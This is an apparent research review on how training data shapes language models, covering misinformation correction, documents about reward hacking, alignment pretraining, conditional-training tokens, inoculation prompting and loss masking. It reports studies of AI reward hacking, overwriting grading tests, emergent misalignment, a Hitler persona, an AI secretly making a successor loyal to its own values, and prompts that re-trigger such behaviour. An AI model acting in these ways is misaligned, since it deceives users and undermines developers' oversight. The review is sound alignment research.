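After 1,000 false statements about each country, eight models preferred the false capital in 96 to 100% of direct comparisons. But in the game, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for the controls. Repeating a bare sentence changed the models' answers to direct questions far more than it changed how they used the fact.

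The correction experiment used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and three sets of 11 capitals. When false statements had replaced the true ones, later training on the truth restored the model's correct direct answers, and it preferred the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons. But it picked the right city on 10.8% of boards, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected by chance. A control model that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same correction.

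Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the fact but not the decisions built on it. The detailed results suggest that the models lost the ability to use what they knew about capitals in this kind of question, rather than that they still believed the false capital. Before the correction, the misinformed models had still picked the right city on 81 to 94% of boards, so their decisions broke down during the correction itself. Afterwards they chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. They answered "true" about half the time whatever the question, and did badly even when the true and false capitals were in the same group, so that believing either one would have led to the right answer.

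The damage was much smaller when the training data contained true statements alongside false ones, as a training corpus normally does. When Tian and Rizoiu kept the true statements in the first stage of training, game accuracy went from 88.8% to 82.7% after correction, and the corrected models did better than their controls in some runs and worse in others. However, the false capital remained closer in probability to the true one. The median gap in log-probability between the two answers was about 5 in the corrected models, compared with 13 to 17 in controls that had received the same correction.

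Leaving the falsehood out of later training didn't remove it from the model. After further training on geography statements that omitted the affected countries, the model began its answer with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Correcting the falsehood did change the answer, though correction may have side effects.

In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu found that correcting only the number in a false claim did little to stop a small model from repeating the claim. Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 said that police had arrested 183 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained the model on versions of the claim that varied the number and the wording separately. After training on passages with the phrase "arrests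 for arson" and the correct figure of 24, the model still asserted arson arrests in 58% of its responses, compared with 67% when the figure was 183. It never did so after training on passages that described the charges correctly, with either number. There were only 12 responses per version, but the difference between the two wordings is large.

### Documents about reward hacking

Training data also contain a lot of writing about how AI systems behave. A model trained on it may come to act like the systems it describes, even if the text contains no examples to copy. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They describe the work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, as preliminary.

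They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents about a fictional version of Claude, Anthropic's model. In one set, Claude "will ALWAYS reward hack when given the chance", and in the other it "will NEVER reward hack". The documents discussed reward hacking in general terms but did not show anyone doing it. They then took pretrained models and trained each on one of the sets for three passes. The "always" set had 149.9 million tokens and the "never" set had 92.3 million, but this difference probably matters little because most of the change came within about the first 59 million tokens.

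The models were then given tasks with some incentive to cheat, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. A second model judged whether each response fit that task's description of reward hacking, such as exaggerating the phone's features. It also checked the tested model's written reasoning for signs that it was trying to maximize reward. The table gives the results for the two models the team considered most capable.

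| Model and measure | Before | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The two sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, but the "always" documents generally increased reward hacking and the "never" documents generally reduced it. Training a model on text about a behaviour is therefore not enough to make the model do it more, because how the text describes the model's own behaviour also matters. However, the "always" documents did not increase reward hacking in one model in the series, and the "never" documents did not reduce it in the smallest.

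The "never" documents also made the XL model reason about reward four times as often as before, even though it hacked less. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the documents contained the argument that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that training on a subject makes a model bring it up more often.

The team also tested which effects remained after more realistic training, using either supervised training on conversations or reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies. Both removed the worst effects. Attempts to overwrite the tests that grade a program, already rare at 0.09% of cases after the "always" documents, fell to about zero. A slight increase in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some of the differences may be due to chance. The benefit of the "never" documents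 persisted after reinforcement learning but not after supervised training.

Another experiment suggests that later training can hide an effect without erasing it. After supervised training had reduced reward-seeking reasoning to a low level in all the models, the team put them in an environment that rewarded hacks. All of them hacked more, but those that had seen the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Training on the synthetic documents also made models less likely to write correct Python functions.

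### Pretraining on stories of good and bad AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied what models read from the start of training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. One model received this mixture unchanged. For another, the team used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more received the full mixture plus synthetic documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens, or 5.5 billion.

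Each test question had two options, one aligned with what the developers want and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The team based the synthetic documents on the scenarios in 2,671 of these questions and held back another 1,503, which came from different sources. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option 50% of the time.

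The table shows how often each model did so. Two of the models saw synthetic documents only in a final stage of one billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The last column gives the rate on the first group of questions after post-training, with a prompt that told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | After post-training |
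|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Badly behaved AI added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

In experiments by Tice and colleagues, documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment rate from 45% to 9%, and the effect carried over to the held-out questions. Documents about badly behaved AI had a much smaller effect when spread throughout training, raising the rate by six points on the matching questions and hardly at all on the held-out ones. A tenth as much of the same kind of text had a far larger effect when added at the end of training. The team could do only one training run per condition, so small differences in the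 table may not mean much.

In the second row, removing ordinary writing about AI lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points. That writing includes many warnings about dangerous AI, from science fiction to research on AI safety, and these could make a model behave more like the AI they describe. But the filter also removed almost everything else about AI, so we can't tell which part of the writing was responsible.

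### Whether the documents condemned the behaviour

Tice and colleagues gave the same instructions to the models that wrote synthetic documents about aligned and misaligned AI. Each document had to explain what the AI did, why it did it and why it would not take the other option. The documents about misaligned AI therefore gave the AI's reasons for behaving badly, and not all of them were warnings. The instructions did not ask the writer to criticise the AI's choice.

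The documents about well-behaved AI are closer to warnings. They mention the bad option and explain why the AI rejected it. In one, an AI reviewing code finds a security flaw and reports it, and the text describes overlooking the flaw as a form of deception. Such documents lowered the misalignment rate well below the level reached by removing discussion of AI. So a text can mention misconduct and still make it less likely, at least when it also shows an AI doing the right thing. In this respect the documents resemble the correction pairs of Raza and colleagues, where a true answer follows the false claim.

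The documents' similarity to the test may also have helped. Stories about kind and virtuous AI characters had much less effect than the documents built around high-stakes choices. Tice and colleagues suggest that too much of the stories' text was plot and scenery, or that a model of this size can't generalise from everyday kindness to dilemmas about power and deception.

Hu and colleagues didn't test condemnation either. They generated their documents from facts about what Claude does, what its training environments are like and what strategy earns the most reward, but didn't include the claim that reward hacking is wrong. The "never" documents describe a well-behaved model without giving an instruction to avoid bad behaviour.

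Neither experiment includes documents that condemn the AI misbehaviour they describe, as news reports about AI incidents usually do. Adding such documents would show whether condemnation cancels the effect of the description. The two studies are evidence that models can take on behaviour that documents attribute to AI systems, and that the effect works in both directions, but they don't establish that a warning about bad behaviour encourages it.

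### What survives further training

Tice and colleagues put all their models through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and then 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model given text about well-behaved AI throughout its earlier training still had a misalignment rate of 9%, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. Adding this text lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

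The model that had read about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up with a misalignment rate of 21%, lower than that of the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But adding the same kind of text at the end of pretraining left the rate at 43%. The first model's rate had also fallen sharply before post-training, early in the stage that used higher-quality material, and the team could not explain why. With only one run, the evidence for their explanation is weak.

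Researchers later found that such effects can be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. In one set of documents, the AI follows a charter of fair rules, and in another it looks for the most profitable choice. The team trained one model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same decision. The model followed the charter in 90% of cases where the motives conflicted. When the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%.

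In conversation, the two versions of the model showed equal knowledge of the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate. Asking a model whether it approves of a rule would therefore not have revealed the change.

Studies disagree about how long the effects of such documents last. Baines and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which the effects tended to disappear when the model was later trained to reason. They also cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which found that documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude improved its behaviour in new situations, and that the improvement could last through reinforcement learning.

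Baines and colleagues also tested whether describing a rule works as well as showing someone follow it. They left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the finetuning examples, so the model could learn them only from the documents. With worked examples in the documents, the model followed these clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without documents about the charter. The improvement shrank when the team replaced the worked examples with the same amount of general description. It also shrank in a smaller model, where documents with worked examples had raised the rate only from 26% to 37%.

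## Labels and instructions that mark unwanted text during training

Developers can mark text that a model should not copy with a written warning or, in conditional training, with a short label. In conditional training, they put one label before good text and another before bad text, and they supply the good label whenever the model is in use. Inoculation prompting, a newer method, adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and developers remove the instruction after training. Both methods keep the next-token loss, so they still train the model to produce the unwanted text. They succeed only if the model produces that text just when the bad label or the instruction is present.

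### Good and bad tokens

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used conditional training from the start of pretraining. They wanted to keep bad text in the data because earlier work had found that filtering it out made models less capable. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A program splits each document into segments (sentences in ordinary text, lines in code) and scores each one, for example by the probability that it is toxic.
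2. The program inserts a "good" token before each segment that scores well enough and a "bad" token before the others.
3. The model trains on the labelled text with the usual next-token loss.
4. To generate text, the developers start with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero, so the model can't introduce a bad segment of its own.

If a polite sentence comes before an insult, the model reads the good token, the polite sentence, the bad token and the insult. Its loss is lowest when it predicts polite text after the good token and insulting text after the bad one. Earlier researchers had labelled whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling individual segments worked much better. They also left the label off 1% of segments at random, which made the model slightly more capable.

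### A comparison of pretraining objectives

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with standard pretraining and with four other ways of using the scores. They trained every model from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, and each had only 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2. In separate experiments, they tried to keep the models from generating toxic language, personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the PEP 8 style guide.

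| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text | Effect on unwanted output | Cost to general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops low-scoring documents and repeats the rest | Large reduction on all three tasks | Largest of all on personal information and code style |
| Conditional training | Labels it with the bad token | Large reduction on all three tasks | Small, except in writing working code |
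| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of its tokens | Large for toxicity, slight for the others | Heavy for toxicity and code |
| Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight in the loss | Slight | Significant |

Standard pretraining produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and conditional training cut this to 0.0011. To estimate general ability, the team measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much more capable model. Every method except conditional training was beaten by another method on both unwanted output and this measure of ability in at least one of the three tasks. Conditional training also slightly outperformed standard training at predicting the last word of a passage. But it did worse than filtering on the HumanEval programming problems, and its text was a little less varied.

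The team then had another model, InstructGPT, write prompts meant to provoke unwanted output. Over ten rounds, it used its most successful prompts as examples for new ones. Conditional training and filtering generally resisted these attacks best, but unlikelihood was far more resistant on toxicity. The most effective prompt against each model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 for the standard model, 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood. But unlikelihood was the least resistant method on personal information, and the unlikelihood model that resisted toxicity so well had very low accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage. After ten rounds, the attacks were still becoming more effective against every method.

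Using the labels from the start of pretraining worked better than introducing them later. On personal information, a model that had the labels throughout pretraining scored 0.0013 (lower is better). Models that began with standard training scored 0.0018 when they switched to feedback for roughly the last half of their tokens, and 0.0023 when they switched for roughly the last tenth. When finetuning introduced the two tokens for the first time, the model also got worse for the first 100 million tokens before it improved.

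The same programs labelled the training text and judged the output, a weakness in these scores that the paper's comparison can't remove. If the toxicity classifier misses a certain kind of insult, the model learns that such insults belong after the good token, and the classifier then misses them in the output too.

### Why a token can work where a warning fails

The good and bad tokens appear throughout the corpus, always with the same meaning, so a model can lower its loss by making its predictions depend on them. Slocum and colleagues put disclaimers at the top of every document about the false claim, so making predictions depend on the disclaimers would not have lowered the loss.

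In conditional training, the developer also runs the model with a different label from the one on the bad text. This label is the good token, which preceded a vast number of acceptable segments in training. Some of what the model learned from the bad segments may still spread to this context, but training on the good segments counteracts it. A training set of disclaimed documents, by contrast, has no example of the subject without a disclaimer.

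Labels alone can make a model write toxic text much less often. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 sentences in the training data are toxic and that the classifier catches 45 of them. The remaining 955 sentences get the good token, and 5 of those are toxic. A model that reproduced these proportions would write toxic sentences 0.5% of the time after the good token, compared with 5% after standard training. But it would still have everything it learned about writing toxic text, and anyone who could run it freely could supply the bad token and get such text almost every time.

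That is useful for some purposes, such as moderating a forum, because a model that can write an insult under the bad token has learned what insults look like. In the first section's terms, conditional training is meant to produce avoidance without removing understanding.

It is less clear that the method would work for false claims. A program can recognise an insult, a phone number or a badly formatted line of code from the text itself, but it cannot tell from the wording alone that "Cakes bake best at 450°F" is false. Even if someone labels the claim correctly, the good token will not help the model answer correctly if no good segment mentions the right temperature, and the false figure may be the only one the model has learned. Labelled falsehoods would need to be accompanied by true statements on the same subject under the good token, much like the correction pairs of Raza and colleagues.

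### Tags with a track record

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing labels on factual claims. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and question-and-answer pairs. The definitions linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz Cleopatra", and the question-and-answer pairs gave facts about that person, such as that xyz was a queen.

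Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and those with the second never did. If a definition with the second tag said that abc was Socrates, for example, the answers about abc didn't fit Socrates. Nothing in the data explained the tags, so the model could learn what they meant only by comparing separate documents.

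In a second stage, the team trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with the same tags but no questions or answers. When the team then asked about these aliases, the model's answers matched the definition slightly more often if the definition had the reliable tag. The training loss had been equal for both kinds of definition.

The model ignored the tags when the first tag was right only half the time, but when it was right 95% of the time, the model relied on the tags more than on whether a particular definition matched the answers. This may explain why it hardly mattered which institutions Slocum and colleagues cited, since nothing in their documents showed that one source was right more often than another.

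Krasheninnikov and colleagues also studied gradients, the directions in which training on each text would move the weights. Before training the model on the new definitions, they compared each definition's gradient with the gradients for questions about the same alias. The directions were more similar when the definition had the reliable tag. In the notation of the first section, earlier training had given the two tags different values of k. The team doesn't know what caused this but suspects a side effect of training on small batches of examples. Larger batches weakened the result, though they also made the model worse overall.

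The effect generally appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did even better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, and the team could not explain why. The unreliable tag made the model use a definition less, which is a weaker effect than treating it as false.

In one variant, the team skipped the first stage and used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" as tags. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model recalled the "is" statements better. But on questions about the person's attributes, such as the country where they lived, "is" had no advantage over "is not". The model had learned the meaning of "not" in pretraining, but that didn't reliably keep it from using the denied statements.

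### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Two groups published a different method in October 2025, in separate papers with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on data that taught a useful skill along with a bad habit. They put an instruction asking for the bad habit in every training prompt, left the replies unchanged, and tested the models without the instruction.

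| Skill in the data | Habit in the data | Instruction during training | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving Python problems | Writing code that passes only the test shown | Write code that works only for this test | More correct programs, fewer cheats |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Giving high ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | Reviews about ambiance have higher ratings | Most of the lost accuracy recovered |
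| Finding greatest common divisors | Telling users that they are right | The user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, slightly worse arithmetic |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Insulting people | Write a mean reply | Less harassment, slightly more persuasive replies |

In the coding experiment, training with two of the four instructions made the model better than it had been before, even though every solution in the training data was a cheat. The model could still use those solutions to learn Python syntax and how to follow a request. Instructions about unrelated matters, such as avoiding C#, had much less effect.

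Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested a simpler case by finetuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model answered other questions in English and often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

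They then studied emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had reported in 2025: a model finetuned to write insecure code without telling the user also behaves badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. When Tan and colleagues trained on the same data under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", this wider misbehaviour almost disappeared, but the model still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed. The prompt kept only the malice it described from spreading, so a developer who wants to stop the insecure code itself would presumably have to ask for insecure code during training.

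Anthropic has since used the method in training its own models. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company reported that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning.

### A smaller push

Both groups explain the results by how much the model has left to learn. Suppose a model gives a cheating line of code a probability of 0.02 when the prompt only asks for a solution. Next-token training then gives that line a push of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 0.90, the push is only 0.10. With k at 0.5, the push that reaches the ordinary prompt falls from 0.49 to 0.05. Learned tags work by changing k, while inoculation makes the push smaller.

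If this is right, the best instruction should be the one that most strongly brings out the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues tested many instructions and, in four cases, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it worked in training. In a fifth case, the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions. None of the instructions made it cheat, but some still helped keep it from learning to cheat. The effect of wording is also hard to predict. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced its later agreement with wrong answers, while "respond as if" was far less effective.

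Tan and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the instruction has to come from earlier training. They first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" then protected the model against learning Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, but "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals.

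The same account fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that instructing a model to pretend kept it from adopting a false belief. With the false story in its system prompt, the model could probably give the false answers already, so it had little left to learn from training on them. The specific disclaimer is harder to explain, because it also summarised the story, which should have made the document easier to predict. Comparing the loss on the first training step under each heading would show whether the disclaimer left the model more to learn.

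Another explanation, which Riché and Warncke argued for in 2026, is that the model ties whatever it learns to the training prompt, so any change of prompt at test time hides it. This can't explain the whole effect, because unrelated instructions work much less well than relevant ones, but several later results suggest that it explains part of it.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" inoculation prompt and then asked it general questions under harmless system prompts. Some of these prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought back misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one finetuned on secure code.

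In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the finetuned model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies in that format. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one, but the other nine almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. They did so nearly every time when the training instruction was restored.

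The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought back the Hitler persona at substantial rates, as did some instructions that shared only a few words with the original. Rates varied widely between training runs, ranging from 0% to 90% under "When roleplaying, be funny!" A second inoculation prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known person of the 20th century might have given, worked much better. The persona then returned only under very similar prompts.

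Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on confident wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully, and measured the wider misbehaviour that followed. When GPT-4.1 learned from another model's answers, 21.6% of its replies to general questions were misaligned under the original instruction. When it learned from answers it had written itself under that instruction, the figure was 11.6%, and it showed no misalignment under a similar harmless prompt or the opposite one. This would be expected on the smaller-push account, since a model's own answers are easier for it to predict. But training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B, and including written reasoning in the training data reduced the misalignment without eliminating it.

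The format of training text can become a cue for bad behaviour even when nobody labels the text. The same team trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model looked well behaved on general questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

Training requests that ask for insecure code for teaching purposes work in a similar way. Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in models trained on them. Dubiński and colleagues put general questions inside a similar classroom request and got misaligned answers 7.1% of the time from GPT-4.1, though hardly ever from GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1, the educational purpose had prevented misaligned answers in ordinary conversation but had also become a trigger for them.

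*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in Qwen2.5 models, the behaviour returned more strongly when a new prompt produced activations closer to those from the inoculated training prompts. Similarity in wording or meaning was a weaker predictor. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the activations cause the behaviour.

One remedy is to leave the instruction off part of the training data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared this with ordinary inoculation prompting in six experiments, each with six kinds of prompt that did not ask for the unwanted trait. The trait leaked less in all 36 comparisons, and in 33 of them the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Examples without the instruction may help the model learn what the instruction changes, by providing the same contrast that good and bad tokens do.

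### A new token with a meaning learned in advance

An instruction in plain English shares words with many other prompts, which is one reason its effects can leak into them. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried a token that the model had never seen. To give the token a meaning, they first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that could behave badly in a "quarantine" mode named by the token but behaved normally outside it.

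Many of these documents resemble warnings. In one, an AI advises someone with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen. A researcher then notes that the reply plays down a possible heart attack and that the AI would recommend emergency care outside the special mode.

The team next trained the model on ordinary conversations and then on about 18,000 conversations in which an assistant gives risky medical, financial or sporting advice. The system prompt said the model was in quarantine mode. Without the token, the finished model gave risky advice on 21% of new questions, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model also kept harmless features of the training data, such as answering in German.

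Ordinary inoculation prompting still did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests. The new token's effect also leaked to prompts that didn't contain it. Writing "quarantine mode" in plain English in the system prompt raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%, and "simulation mode" raised it to 43%.

Before the training on risky advice, however, none of these prompts had produced risky advice, and misalignment on the broader tests was 2%, even though the model had already read hundreds of millions of tokens about misbehaving AI, with examples of what such an AI would say. The documents explained when the behaviour applied, and many conversations with a normal assistant came after them, so we can't tell which of the two kept the model from misbehaving. Adding more documents did not always help. After training on 1.8 billion tokens of them, the final model gave risky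 advice 38% of the time, compared with 26% for a similar model trained on 300 million.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried documents that gave the token a harmless meaning, such as relating every question to baking. On average, these reduced risky advice by 9 percentage points, compared with 32 for documents about unsafe behaviour. On the broader tests, they reduced misalignment by 13 points, compared with 20 for the documents about unsafe behaviour. Much of the protection on those tests may therefore come from using a different prompt in training than in use, as Riché and Warncke argued.

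Under some conditions, a token with a learned meaning works better than ordinary inoculation. In a sports task from *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), trigger prompts brought out the unwanted trait in a Qwen model 44% of the time after ordinary inoculation and 0.1% of the time with a learned token. The learned token also preserved far more of the desired trait, 98.5% compared with 19.3%.

### Inoculation adapters

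Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the instruction with a LoRA adapter, a small, removable set of extra weights that developers can train while the rest of the model stays fixed. They first trained one adapter on examples of only the unwanted trait. With that adapter attached and frozen, they trained a second on the mixed data, then discarded the first and kept the second. The first adapter already made the unwanted text likely, so training pushed the second less towards producing it.

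In one experiment, the mixed data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. The team wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. They trained the first adapter on unrelated conversations in which another model had rewritten the replies to be blatantly misaligned. With this adapter in place, the model learned French about as well as with inoculation prompting and was less misaligned afterwards. An adapter trained on the same questions as the mixed data worked no better, so developers could reuse one adapter for several tasks.

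Adapters also work for traits that no prompt can bring out. The team trained a model on French text in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount that depends on the letter's position in the word. The model didn't know the cipher, so an instruction to use it had little effect, and inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning it. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training text contained no unencoded French. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce any when asked, where inoculation prompting had failed.

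An adapter with random weights made no difference, and one trained on an unrelated trait helped only somewhat. These results support the idea that the adapter has to carry the unwanted trait, although the second is again consistent with part of the benefit coming from the change between training and use.

Because developers remove the adapter, no phrase in a user's prompt can restore it. In three experiments where inoculation prompting let harmless prompts trigger the trait, the basic adapter added no such triggers. An automated search for prompts that produced harmful answers also found none that worked significantly better on the adapter-trained models than on the original. Riché and colleagues call this result weak evidence because a search can miss triggers.

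The basic adapter also suppressed some of what the team wanted the model to learn. Two variants, which use trainable gates to adjust how strongly the adapter acts on each token, kept more of the desired trait but suppressed the unwanted one less, and one brought back several triggers. Averaged over nine experiments, the adapters balanced keeping the desired trait against suppressing the unwanted one better than inoculation prompting did, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell by how much.

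## Letting the model read marked words without training it to write them

Loss masking removes unwanted text from the loss, whereas labels and inoculation prompts leave it in. Developers keep the chosen words in the training text, so the model reads them and uses them to predict what comes next, but it isn't trained to predict the words themselves. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, trace the method to Llama 2, whose developers wanted the model to answer prompts without learning to write them. *Beyond Belief* (2026) describes using the same method for misinformation, with the false text in a user's message and the loss computed only on the reply.

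### A masked email signature

Kosireddy and Lucas finetuned the smallest GPT-2 on Enron emails, after adding an invented signature with an address and phone number to 100 of them. When prompted with the first words of the signature, the model completed it in all 100 samples after ordinary finetuning and in none after finetuning with the signature masked. Even when prompted with a single space, the ordinarily finetuned model wrote out the signature 47% of the time.

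Their second test shows that masked words still work as context. They inserted the phrase "milk represent particular" in 100 emails and added a conspicuous watermark sentence at the end of each. When given the phrase, the model trained with it masked produced the watermark in 89% of samples, compared with 75% for the model trained without masking. Kosireddy and Lucas think this difference may be due to the small samples. The model trained without masking wrote the phrase unprompted in 6% of samples. The masked model never did, though 100 samples could easily miss a rate of 1%.

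The masked model had learned to write the watermark after the phrase without learning to write the phrase itself. A trainer might hope to mask false claims in the same way, so that a model learns to refute them without learning to repeat them.

### Two losses for risky words

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, turned the idea into a method for pretraining. They call it SLUNG, for "Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate". A classifier first marks each token as risky or safe. The loss on a text is then

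L = −Σ [(1 − lᵢ) · log pᵢ + lᵢ · fᵢ],

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after all the tokens before it, and lᵢ is 1 for a risky token and 0 for a safe one. Safe tokens contribute the usual next-token loss. For risky tokens, Wang and colleagues tried two choices of f:

- In the masked version, fᵢ = 0, so a risky token adds nothing to the loss.
- In the unlikelihood version, fᵢ = log(1 − pᵢ), so a risky token adds −log(1 − pᵢ). This penalty is 0.01 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.01, and 4.6 when it gives it 0.99.

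In the first section's example of four answers, masking would set every push in the table to zero, while the unlikelihood loss would lower the false claim's logit.

The model can still learn from the risky words because it is trained to predict the safe words that follow. Suppose a commenter insults someone and the next person writes "Please don't talk to people like that." The model will predict the reply better if it represents the first comment as an insult. Because later tokens attend to earlier ones, the loss on the reply also changes how the model processes the insult. If nothing in the safe text depends on the insult, training does little to teach the model what it means.

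### Toxic text from Reddit

Wang and colleagues tested the method on OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its training data. They took a checkpoint from near the end of pretraining and finished the run on about 4 billion tokens. They replaced some of the ordinary documents with 212 million tokens of Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter, about 5% of the total.

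Much of this text was harmless. The classifier scored each sentence from 0 to 1, and the team counted scores below 0.0001 as not toxic and scores above 0.99 as definitely toxic, with a third group in between. Only 34 million tokens were in the definitely toxic group. The table shows what each model did with the three groups and its perplexity on new, harmless Reddit text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

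| Model | Not toxic (97M tokens) | Possibly toxic (81M) | Definitely toxic (34M) | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Harmless sentences only | Usual loss | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training | Usual loss | Usual loss | Usual loss | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | Usual loss | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Usual loss | Usual loss | Unlikelihood loss | 17.91 |

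To measure toxic output, the team had each model continue 2,000 prompts and scored the results with Perspective API, a separate toxicity detector. To measure recognition, they trained a linear probe on the model's last-layer activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

The model trained in the ordinary way on the Reddit text produced the most toxic output by a clear margin. The original model produced the least but was the worst at recognising toxic comments, and training it on the harmless sentences alone did not help. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognised toxic comments better than the ordinarily trained model and produced far less toxic output. The advantage remained after the team finetuned all the models on 150,000 instruction examples.

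Neither version made the model worse at predicting its usual kind of text, on which every model the team trained had a perplexity of 10.82 or 10.83. But training on Reddit improved the unlikelihood model's predictions of harmless Reddit text only about half as much as it improved the masked model's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general. They penalized only the definitely toxic sentences because penalizing the doubtful ones too made the model slightly worse.

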